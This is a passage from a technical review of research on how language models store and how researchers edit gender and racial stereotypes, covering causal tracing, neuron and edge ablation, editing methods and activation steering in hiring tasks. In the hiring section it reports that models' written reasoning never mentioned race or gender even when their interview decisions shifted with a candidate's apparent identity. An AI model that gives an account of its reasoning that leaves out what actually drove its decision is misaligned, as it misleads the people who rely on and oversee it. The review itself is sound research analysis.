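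None of these follow-ups repeats FAST or the sequential edits by Yan and colleagues, and neither of those studies used a model larger than Llama 2 7B. The new tests of BiasEdit stop at 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how trained editors would perform on the much larger models now in use.

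## Do stereotypes share the storage mechanism of facts?

Researchers borrowed most of their methods for locating and editing stereotypes from work on facts, and many of these methods give results for both. It is tempting to conclude that a model stores the link between nurses and women in the same way as the location of the Space Needle. That conclusion combines four claims:

- The same kind of component, the MLP layer, does the work.
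- It does the work at the same token position.
- The same formula can edit both.
- Researchers can change one association without changing others.

Facts and stereotypes look similar in component, position and formula, but grammar does too, so the similarity is less informative. Facts and stereotypes differ most clearly in how easily one association can be changed without changing others.

### The same kind of component

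Causal tracing points to MLPs for both facts and stereotypes, but at different depths. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects in the middle layers for facts, whereas Cai and colleagues found them in the early layers for gender bias. The role of MLPs in stereotypes also varies between models, since restoring the early MLPs in OLMo 2 recovered little of its preference for the stereotype.

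Facts and stereotypes seem similar in searches for individual neurons, but the same search also works for grammar. The original search for knowledge neurons found two to five per fact, and Voria and colleagues found similarly few after rewriting stereotypes as triples. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used integrated gradients to find the neurons that make BERT choose "those" over "that" in sentences like "Carl cures those horses".

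Two neurons stood out, both near the top of BERT's 12 layers. One made "these" and "those" more likely, and the other did the same for "this" and "that". Suppressing the plural neuron also made "two" and "several" less likely, although the search had used neither word. It had the same effect on "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

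Niu and colleagues then compared these results with those for facts. The number of neurons and their consistency across prompts fell in the same range, and both kinds of neurons were concentrated in the top layers. Suppressing the neurons had a weak effect in both cases. It overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices on the grammar tests, and earlier tests on facts had success rates between 1.7% and 47.9%. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

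The plural of "that" also maps to a few neurons in the top layers, so finding facts and stereotypes there is not evidence that they share a special store. This is compatible with the memory view, because the key-value description does not limit the memory to facts, and Geva and colleagues had already found neurons that respond to a single word. Number agreement could be one more association in a general-purpose memory that also holds capitals and stereotypes. The weak effect of suppressing one or two neurons only counts against storage in those neurons, since an association may be spread over many others. This is a good defence of MLPs as memories, but it means giving up the idea that facts and stereotypes have something in common that other associations lack.

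*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) tested whether grammar and other abilities use the same circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. It compared circuits for five tasks about linguistic rules and five about using language in the world. The two groups' circuits overlapped only slightly. The circuits for linguistic rules didn't overlap much with one another either, although they were better at performing each other's tasks. Two abilities can therefore occupy the same layers but use mostly different connections, and low overlap doesn't prove that they work differently.

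In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same search method on gender prompts and on facts, in the same small GPT-2 models. They define a neuron as one entry of the MLP's output. The method gives each neuron a setting between 0 (its normal activation) and 1 (its activation from an altered prompt). It adjusts all the settings together by gradient descent, with a penalty that pushes them towards 0 or 1 and keeps the number of selected neurons small.

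In DistilGPT2, selecting up to 10% of the neurons this way changed the bias ratio for occupations by a factor of about 313, compared with 104 for neurons ranked one at a time. For facts, the scores were 286 and 25. Both kinds of association therefore seem to depend on combinations of neurons. But the gender and fact scores are not comparable, because the researchers swapped words to test gender and added noise to test facts. Their published formula for facts also can't exceed 1, so the reported fact scores must come from a different measure.

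The search method also changed which layers looked important. For occupations in GPT-2 medium, the joint search favoured the first layer, while ranking neurons one at a time favoured later layers. The study doesn't compare the neurons selected for gender with those selected for facts, which would be the most direct test of a shared store.

### The same token position

For both facts and stereotypes, tracing found an early site at the last token of the subject ("Needle" or "nurse") and a late site at the end of the prompt. A decoder reads the subject at the early site and predicts the next word at the late site, so almost any association with the subject should have effects at both.

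Niu and colleagues traced grammatical agreement in GPT-2 XL and could not distinguish the early site from the late one. The same was true of many facts, so the two-site pattern is not a reliable sign of factual recall.

The layer identified can also change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 when the prompt began "You can find the Eiffel Tower", and to layer 20 when the prompt called the tower an iconic structure. A gap of a few layers between a fact and a stereotype is therefore weak evidence that they are stored differently if their prompts are worded differently.

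### The same edit formula

The formulas for editing facts also work on stereotypes. LSDM adapts MEMIT's formula, and ROME reversed most of the StereoSet preferences tested in Llama 2. But ROME can edit grammar too. Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". Success with the same formula is therefore not evidence that facts and stereotypes share a storage mechanism of their own.

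How far an edit spreads is more informative. The grammar edit changed the verb after "the authors" but not after "the pilots". Edits to facts were also narrow. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". After another edit, the model's output was to see a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". In larger tests, ROME succeeded on more than 96% of the edited facts but did much worse when the prompt reversed the relation or used a synonym.

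LSDM's effect was broader, since the gap between the pronouns fell by about a third even for occupations outside the edit. But that edit covered 299 occupations at once, while each of these ROME edits changed a single association.

### One direction for hundreds of occupations

Edits to stereotypes may spread differently from edits to facts because the associations have different structures. A fact about a capital links one country to one city, while occupation stereotypes link hundreds of words to a few group labels.

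Suppose $n$ countries have perpendicular keys $k_i$ of length one, and the matrix must return a different city vector $v_i$ for each:

$$W_{\text{capitals}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

If the city vectors are independent, this matrix needs $n$ separate output directions. For occupations, the gender part of every value can point along a single direction $u$. A number $g_i$ then sets the strength and sign of each stereotype:

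$$W_{\text{gender}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,u\,k_i^{\top}=u\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i k_i\Big)^{\top}=u\,w^{\top}$$

The sum reduces to two vectors, $w$ and $u$. The dot product of $w$ with an occupation's key gives its stereotype value $g$, and the matrix outputs $gu$. If $g$ is −0.8 for "nurse" and 0.6 for "plumber", the outputs are $-0.8u$ and $0.6u$. Projecting out $u$ removes the stereotype for every occupation at once. An edit can change only "nurse" if the keys are perpendicular, but if they overlap, it also affects related occupations.

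Real models are more complicated than this simplest case. *Dual Debiasing* found the stereotype spread thinly over many directions in Llama 2 13B.

Facts and stereotypes also don't differ cleanly in structure. Many countries share a continent, and many people share a native language. In the collection of facts that Niu and colleagues used, only "capital" and "capital of" pair items one to one. The word "actress" refers to a woman by definition, but this fact has the same structure as a stereotype.

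Facts also differ from one another in how models retrieve them. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested whether one linear map per relation could turn a model's representation of a subject into its answer. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the model's answer more than 60% of the time. For company CEOs, it did so at most 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies.

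*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) found that the subjects' representations in a neutral prompt largely predict which relations can be decoded linearly. It attributes most of the variation to the entities involved. Comparing a fact about the Space Needle with a stereotype about nurses may therefore reveal a difference between landmarks and occupations rather than between facts and stereotypes.

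A small, informal experiment with GPT-J tested whether the values that ROME writes share a gender direction. It used 500 female and 500 male names in prompts of the form "Name: … Gender:". To reverse the model's answer for a name, ROME replaces the layer's value $v$ with a new one, $v^*$. The experimenter trained a linear classifier on 70% of the differences $\Delta v=v^*-v$, one for each name. On the rest, it distinguished female-to-male changes from male-to-female ones with 100% accuracy.

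The experimenter then constructed a single vector that the classifier rated as strongly female-to-male. Adding it changed the model's answer from female to male for new female names except "Sabrina", and left the answer for a male name unchanged. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. One vector could therefore replace a separate edit for each name, as the formula with a shared $u$ predicts.

The experiment tested the vector on only a few names, and the vector did more than switch the gender, since the text after the gender also changed completely. The vector may represent the answers "male" and "female" more than gender itself, because every edit targeted one of those words. A classifier might find an equally good direction for any question with two answers. The gender of the names is also closer to a fact than to a stereotype. Better evidence that occupations share a direction comes from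 OLMo-7B-Instruct, where an activation from a request about prostate cancer changed "she" to "he" in occupation prompts.

### Stereotypes and definitional gender in the same neurons

If "nurse" and "actress" share a gender direction, removing the stereotype that nurses are women should also damage the model's knowledge that actresses are women by definition. In the regression on people's ratings, DAMA removed 88% of LLaMA 7B's definitional signal along with the stereotype. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) looked for the overlap inside Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B.

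Their prompts use the same templates and answers but differ in where the gender comes from. In "The sister is nice, isn't", the subject states the gender, while in "The nurse is nice, isn't", only a stereotype suggests it. For each kind of prompt, they found the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour, then tested it on the other kinds. In Llama, the circuit for stating the gender of a stereotyped subject, such as a nurse, fully reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts where a pronoun had already revealed the gender.

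The circuit search may overestimate this overlap. It compares each prompt with an altered version, and for stereotypes the researchers replaced the occupation with a word such as "woman", which is gendered by definition rather than by stereotype. The early word-swap experiments had the same problem.

Their experiment with individual neurons avoids the swap. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons behind stereotypical answers, then suppressed those neurons. The table shows the results for Llama. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the masculine and feminine answers. Stated gender includes names and pronouns as well as words like "sister".

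| Neurons suppressed | Gap, stereotypes | Gap, stated gender | Expected answer preferred, stereotypes | Expected answer preferred, stated gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 78.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 16.7 | 38.5 | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 7.5 | 18.0 | 52.5% | 89.6% |

Suppressing 50 neurons reduced the gap by 66% for stereotypes and by 59% for stated gender, while suppressing 50 random neurons had no significant effect. Suppressing 50 neurons that the search had selected only for stereotypes didn't change any of the model's choices. The neurons that matter most for stereotypes therefore also affect stated gender.

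Some of the shared neurons may simply help the model produce a pronoun. After Veloso and Schütze suppressed five neurons in OLMo, personal pronouns among its top ten predictions fell from 308 to 130 across a set of prompts, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. As with DAMA, the gap can shrink just because the model uses gendered pronouns less often.

### Removing bias without losing recognition

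Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about whether bias can be separated from legitimate knowledge. They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or occupations and asked it to label each item. The five tasks covered the race and gender of names, and the race, gender and education of people in 41 occupations.

Names serve as the control, because a debiased model should still recognise "Santos" as a typically Hispanic name. Assigning a race or gender to an occupation requires a stereotype. Education falls between these two cases, since many occupations have educational requirements.

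The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream into features, so their results don't isolate the MLPs. They compared four ways to select features for removal:

- Attribution selects the 100 features per layer with the largest estimated effect on the answer.
- Correlation selects the 100 features per layer whose activity best matches a demographic label.
- Intersection keeps only the features that both methods select.
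- Non-overlap keeps the attribution features that correlation does not select.

The measure of bias was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels and a reference. The reference was an equal split for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. The table shows the main results. For race and gender, the removed features came from the tasks with names.

| Category | Features removed | Accuracy on names | Bias for occupations | Change in bias |
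|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 87.3% | 0.686 | – |
| Gender | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | −6% |
| Gender | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 | −4% |
| Race | None | 94.9% | 0.910 | – |
| Race | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | −34% |
| Race | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | +24% |
| Race | Intersection | 95.1% | 1.784 | +96% |
| Education | None | – | 1.692 | – |
| Education | Attribution | – | 2.969 | +75% |
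| Education | Correlation | – | 1.172 | −31% |

For race, removing the attribution features eliminated a third of the bias and lowered accuracy on names by only two points. This is evidence that the model can lose some racial stereotypes and still recognise names. Bias fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

For gender, the model stayed accurate on names but kept 94% of the bias. The result was better on Winogender, where removing attribution features raised accuracy on sentences that contradict a stereotype from 69.6% to 79.6%. However, all four methods of selecting features raised it to at least 78.3%. If the choice of features matters so little, removing random features might work too, and a test would show whether it does.

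The method can also damage the model's predictions about education. Without the attribution features, the model assigned a bachelor's degree to every teacher and to most counsellors, who had mostly been assigned a master's degree before. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse", because the model seems to default to the most common answer.

Their cross-task results bear more directly on whether stereotypes and facts share storage. Removing attribution features for gender stereotypes about occupations lowered gender bias by only 3.5% but moved the education labels 34% further from the labour statistics. Removing the features for racial stereotypes lowered racial bias by 23% and moved the education labels 19% further away. These features therefore also help the model use information about occupations, although removing them barely affects its recognition of names.

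Many of the strongest attribution features for names respond to dates, numbers, program code or technical language. The researchers interpret these features as cues that the model associates with competence and therefore with certain groups. The features could also help the model produce a formatted list, which every task requires. Removing them made the output about 30% less predictable to another language model, which fits the second explanation. The format also affected the results for race. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, removing features increased racial bias with every selection method.

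Part of the disagreement with *GKnow* may come from using different measures. Accuracy on names falls only when a loss is large enough to change the model's answer. In *GKnow*, suppressing ten neurons lowered accuracy on stated gender by only 1.1 percentage points but shrank the probability gap by 12%. Gemma's probability gap on names could likewise have shrunk without lowering its accuracy.

### Matching a stereotype with a fact

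A fair test would compare stereotypes with facts that are otherwise as similar as possible. Both could concern the same occupations, so that differences between occupations don't affect the result. For example, "The roofer said that" tests whether the model prefers "he" to "she", and "A roofer mostly works" tests whether it prefers "outdoors" to "indoors". Both prompts compare two common words. Researchers would need several wordings of each prompt, because the layer that tracing identifies changes easily with wording. They could also match how often the occupation and the answer occur together in the training text, at least for models whose training text is public.

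Facts and stereotypes would also need to be scored with the same metric. *Counteracts* (2023) points out that a fact has one true answer, while an unbiased model should divide its preference evenly between the genders. Studies of facts therefore usually measure the probability of the right answer, while studies of stereotypes measure the gap in preference between the genders. A signed gap between two answers would work for both. Both tests would also use the same noise and restore the same sites.

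The overlap between stereotypes and facts would still need a baseline, such as the overlap between two unrelated facts about the same occupations. If stereotypes shared as many neurons with facts as facts did with each other, that would support the idea that both are stored in the same way. As a second test, researchers could edit out the model's preference for "he" after "roofer" and check whether it still predicts that roofers work outdoors, then do the reverse. Including words like "actress", which are gendered by definition, would show whether the stereotype is closer to other knowledge about occupations or to definitional gender.

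Existing studies each cover part of this design. Veloso and Schütze used the same templates, answers and models for stereotypes and definitional gender, but they did not test other kinds of facts, match frequencies or compare token positions. Yan, Wei and colleagues included facts such as the location of the Space Needle, but with different prompts, disruptions and scores. Shan and Mueller used the same occupations for gender, race and education, but their education task has five possible answers while their gender task has two.

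## Side effects, stability and the editing of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency that a model shows across many prompts, whereas a fact, such as the capital of Ireland, is a single answer that a suitable prompt retrieves. A model's preference for "he" after "engineer" is a disposition only if it recurs when the verb, the tense and the rest of the story change.

Stereotyping is a useful case for testing whether researchers can edit a disposition by changing a few components. Bias is measurable, since an unbiased model should treat two groups alike or answer "Unknown". Every stereotype can be phrased in many ways, so researchers can tell whether an edit changed the model's general tendency or only its response to one sentence. They can also check whether the edit damaged legitimate knowledge about the same groups, such as the gender of "actress".

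Debiasing often does some harm to a model's general performance. Suppressing neurons in several languages lowered Llama's accuracy on knowledge tests by ten points, and DAMA raised perplexity by about a tenth. Two studies examined such side effects by tracing the connections between components.

### Scoring the connections

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) studied GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama 2. It scored edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Because every component reads the residual stream, an attention head or MLP has an edge to almost every later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

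One set of prompts covered 224 nationalities, as in "Afghan people are so". The other covered 320 occupations, as in "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". The measure $L$ was the total probability of positive words, or of stereotypically male words, among the model's ten most likely next words. For each prompt, the researchers made a corrupted version with a nationality or occupation that they had found to be neutral ("Emirati" or "broadcaster"). They then used edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to edges. The score of an edge from component $s$ to component $t$ is

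$$\text{score}(s\to t)=\left|\nabla_{a_t}L\cdot(a_s^{\text{clean}}-a_s^{\text{corr}})\right|$$

An edge scores highly if the output of $s$ differs between the two prompts and $L$ is sensitive to that difference at $t$.

The highest-scoring edges mostly involved MLPs. For nationality in GPT-2 small, the top edge ran from the last MLP to the output, followed by edges from the first MLP to the third and second. In Llama 2, the top three edges for gender connected the last two MLPs to each other or to the output. An edge into the output matters for almost any prediction, so a high score there is no better evidence of storage than the late sites in causal tracing.

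Important edges clustered in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 small and in five of the 36 layers of GPT-2 large. In Llama 2 they clustered in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, almost half of the network. Chandna and colleagues conclude that a few edges encode the bias, but to lower the measure $L$ by 90% they had to ablate the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 small (about 13,000 edges) and Llama 2, and 60% in GPT-2 large. Since $L$ measures only the probability of certain words, it would also fall if the ablation made the model's output incoherent.

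The important edges also depended on the wording. Adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality prompts left little overlap between the two sets of top edges. It also changed the bias itself. The number of nationalities with mainly positive continuations fell from 139 to 69 in GPT-2 large and rose from 92 to 141 in GPT-2 small. A preference is hardly a disposition if two extra words can reverse it, so the change in edges is unsurprising. The gender prompts gave more consistent results, and the top edges for sentences about a mistake overlapped substantially with those for sentences about a miracle.

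Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test prompts, also noticeably changed the top edges for nationality in all three models, even though the researchers report that the bias did not change.

### Damage to other language tasks

To reduce bias, Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations on the top 400 edges in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 large and 3,000 in Llama 2 with those from a corrupted input. They then did the same while the models performed two other tasks: judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (the CoLA test) and finding the names of people, places and organisations (named-entity recognition). Each cell gives the percentage change in bias, acceptability judgements and entity recognition, in that order.

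| Prompts used to find the edges | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | −35.9 / −22.6 / −20.4 | +8.9 / −3.1 / −6.0 | −9.2 / −2.1 / −0.0 |
| Nationality, with "As expected," | −30.4 / −18.1 / −12.6 | −71.3 / −4.7 / −3.4 | −35.4 / −0.0 / +0.0 |
| Gender, mistake | −21.9 / −0.7 / −2.7 | −2.9 / −6.4 / −0.2 | −28.8 / −5.7 / −6.3 |
| Gender, miracle | −19.9 / −2.6 / −2.8 | −1.2 / −10.0 / −1.2 | −25.0 / −7.1 / −3.9 |

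The researchers describe a fundamental trade-off between reducing bias and preserving other abilities, but the table shows no consistent ratio between the reduction in bias and the loss of ability. In Llama 2, editing one set of edges reduced bias by 35% with almost no loss of other abilities, while in GPT-2 large, editing another set reduced bias by 1% and lowered performance on acceptability by 10%.

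The corrupted inputs for these tasks may have caused much of the damage. The researchers made them by replacing nouns with "XYZ" or by swapping two words at random. Swapping words often makes a sentence ungrammatical, and replacing nouns removes the names that entity recognition has to find. Patching activations from these inputs into any edge that carries information about the words could lower the scores. The study does not include a comparison with random edges, which would show whether patching the bias edges lowers the scores more.

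### "Us versus them" bias

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*. They defined "us versus them" bias as the tendency to continue text about "we" more positively than text about "they". They tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 660 prompts about 165 identities, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The corrupted prompts replaced the identity with "abc", or "we" with "they". The score was the probability of happy next words minus that of unhappy ones, based on a list of words that people had rated for happiness.

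By this formula, the next words were slightly happier after "they" than after "we" in all four models (0.267 against 0.233 in Llama 3). This is the opposite of the bias under study, unless the researchers reversed the sign for "they" without saying so. Longer text did show the expected bias. In 75 pairs of 30-token continuations from Llama 3, the average score was 0.222 for "we" and 0.165 for "they", and the gaps in the other models were similar or larger.

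The evidence that the bias is localised comes mainly from attribution scores. In most cases, removing the top 5% of edges eliminated at least 90% of the total score. But these scores are estimates, and actual patching had much smaller effects. Patching the top 1% of edges reduced the measured bias by 3% in GPT-2 small and 36% in Llama 3, and patching 10% hardly increased the effect in either Llama model. In a separate test, keeping only the top 30 edges changed the "we" score by 61% to 86% of its original value, so those edges cannot reproduce most of it.

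Chandna and colleagues had earlier found important edges mostly in the early layers of GPT-2 small and Llama 2. Prama and colleagues used the same technique on the same models but found few important edges in early layers, with peaks around layers 8 and 9 in GPT-2 small and layer 20 in Llama 2. The two studies used different prompts and measures, and location again seems to depend on both.

To test stability, Prama and colleagues fine-tuned each model and compared its top 300 edges before and after. Training on Shakespeare preserved 92% of the "we" edges in GPT-2 small but only 2% in Llama 2. Training designed to reduce the bias preserved 98% in GPT-2 small and none in Llama 3. But after the same training, Llama 3 kept 84% of the edges in the list for both kinds of prompt combined, so stability depends heavily on which prompts produce the list.

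The claim that bias is entangled with other abilities is based on the following results. Each cell compares patching the top 1% of edges with patching the same number of random edges. HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Model | Fall in bias: top / random | Fall in acceptability score: top / random | Fall in HellaSwag score: top / random | Increase in perplexity: top / random |
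|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.2% / 1.6% | 9.3% / 13.0% | 7.0% / 5.5% | 440 / 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 large | 14.8% / 5.7% | 12.3% / 15.8% | 23.7% / 29.0% | 2,020 / 1,536,265 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4% / 6.3% | 18.2% / 16.4% | 64.2% / 65.6% | 6,256 / 8,023 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6% / 9.9% | 20.7% / 19.0% | 54.0% / 50.4% | 101,349 / 303,301 |

Patching the top edges reduced bias two to four times as much as patching random ones, which is good evidence that the top edges influence the bias score. But patching random edges did about as much harm to the other tests and more harm to perplexity. The results therefore show that this kind of patching breaks the models, not that the edges for bias are unusually important for language. The patched Llama 3's perplexity is not much better than 128,256, which is what a model would get by guessing uniformly from Llama 3's vocabulary.

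### Why edges can move while a site stays put

The sites that Yahia and colleagues traced were much more stable and barely changed under instruction tuning. The researchers also followed OLMo 2 1B through training and found that the bias appeared within roughly the first 7% of pre-training, then stayed fairly level.

The two results are compatible because a site is a much coarser unit than an edge. The top 300 edges are less than 0.06% of the edges in Llama 3. If thousands of others have nearly the same score, a small change in the weights can replace most of the list while the same layers keep the same role. Computing the list separately on two halves of the prompts, with the model unchanged, would show how much of the turnover is noise. Researchers could also check whether fine-tuning replaces as many of the top edges for a harmless behaviour.

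If the disposition stays the same across versions of a model but its edges change, an edit to a few edges is unlikely to work on another version. An alternative is to remove information about race or gender wherever it appears.

### Removing race and gender at every layer

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took this approach with hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector and asked whether to interview the candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Each prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

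These instructions kept the gap in interview rates close to zero when prompts were short. The gap grew to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates, when the researchers added realistic details such as a description of Meta's company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta description. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity.

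The researchers then edited the activations of four open models while they ran. At each layer, they averaged the activations for the two groups in a separate set of artificial prompts. The difference between the averages, scaled by how much each entry usually varies, gives a direction $u_d$ for race and another for gender. The target $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. At every layer and token, the edit replaces the activation $v$ with

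$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d$$

Suppose one group averages 4 along the race direction and the other averages 2. The edit moves every activation to the midpoint, 3, whether it started at 5 or at 1. A plain projection would instead set the value to zero, which is outside the normal range of either group. That simpler edit severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

Moving activations to the midpoint reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. The directions came from other prompts, so this was a demanding test of generalisation.

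| Model | MMLU before and after | Interview rate, short prompts | Interview rate, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to bias correction, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising one group to the level of the other increases the average rate by 6 points, and doing so for both race and gender would increase it by about 12. The actual increase was 13.5, so the edit also made the model more lenient.

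An edit at a single site has transferred less well. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, edited one layer of Gemma 2B at the last token of the prompt. They searched for a 500-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that, when swapped between two applicants, changed the decision as swapping their names would. Averaging this subspace over applicants of all races reduced a measure of racial inequality by 58% for university admissions and 38% for hiring.

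When the admissions prompt was a bulleted list instead of sentences, however, the same edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The inequality measure also fell, from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because the model rejected almost everyone.

This contrast favours editing many layers but doesn't prove that the number of layers caused the difference. Karvonen and Marks used models at least six times as large and different methods for finding and changing the representation. Neither study compares one layer with many while keeping everything else the same.

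The two approaches also have a different aim from edits to stereotypes. Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants, whereas the larger models favoured Black ones. Removing information about race, like hiding the names on applications, would reduce either preference. Karvonen and Marks changed what the model can use in a decision, but not necessarily what it associates with each group. They note that an edited model may still associate nurses with caregiving, and perhaps with gender.

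### Tests for an edited disposition

A convincing edit should work on unseen wording, since an extra phrase or a bulleted list can change the result. It should also work on a second benchmark. Yahia and colleagues found that leaving Reddit text out of the training data moved race scores in opposite directions on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Among ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 4 points overall but by 19 points for physical appearance, so a small gain in one category could be luck. The second benchmark should include groups that the edit did not target, as in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which trains three models to avoid gender bias and then retests them on nine attributes.

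Testing models on free generation and realistic decisions matters because people rarely use a model to choose between two pronouns. The hiring study shows that a model can appear fair in a short test but become biased when the prompt resembles actual use.

Tests of retained facts need to include facts about the groups concerned, which general tests such as MMLU hardly cover.

Finally, edits must survive later fine-tuning, because developers routinely fine-tune models for new purposes. The best evidence so far concerns edits to facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models and then trained the models on unrelated common-sense questions. After 100 MEMIT edits, training all the weights lowered the edits' success rate from 99.1% to 98.0% in GPT-J, but from 86.0% to 22.7% in Llama 2. Training only small added matrices lowered the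 rate in Llama 2 to 76.3%.

Studies disagree on whether freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning preserves the edits. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the other layers removed more edits than training the whole model, but *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edits last longer when further training avoids the edited layer. It also finds that edited facts are less durable than those learned in pre-training, possibly because an edit is stored in one layer while ordinary training spreads knowledge over many. If stereotypes behave the same way, fine-tuning could weaken the edit and let the original preference return. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* gives some reason to expect this, since it concludes that biases from pre-training persist through fine-tuning.

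The table shows which tests five methods have faced. A dash means that the main results include no such test.

| Test | LSDM | DAMA | BiasEdit | FAST | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen wording or cases | New occupations: gap fell by a third | New professions: almost no stereotype left in LLaMA 7B | Synonyms: mixed results | Close paraphrases: near 50 in BERT | Real résumés: gaps under 2.5 points |
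| Second benchmark | Three sets of sentences, one measure | WinoBias and StereoSet: small gains | CrowS-Pairs: close to 50 | Stereotypes from six datasets | – |
| Free generation | – | – | – | – | – |
| Realistic decision or task | – | Translation, with a later version | – | – | Hiring |
| Facts about the groups | – | Most definitional gender lost in LLaMA 7B | – | 96% kept in BERT, 79% in Llama 2 | – |
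| Further training | – | – | – | – | – |

Passing all six tests would mean little unless the same edited model passed them all, because a developer can release only one set of weights. BiasEdit's main scores each come from a different edit.
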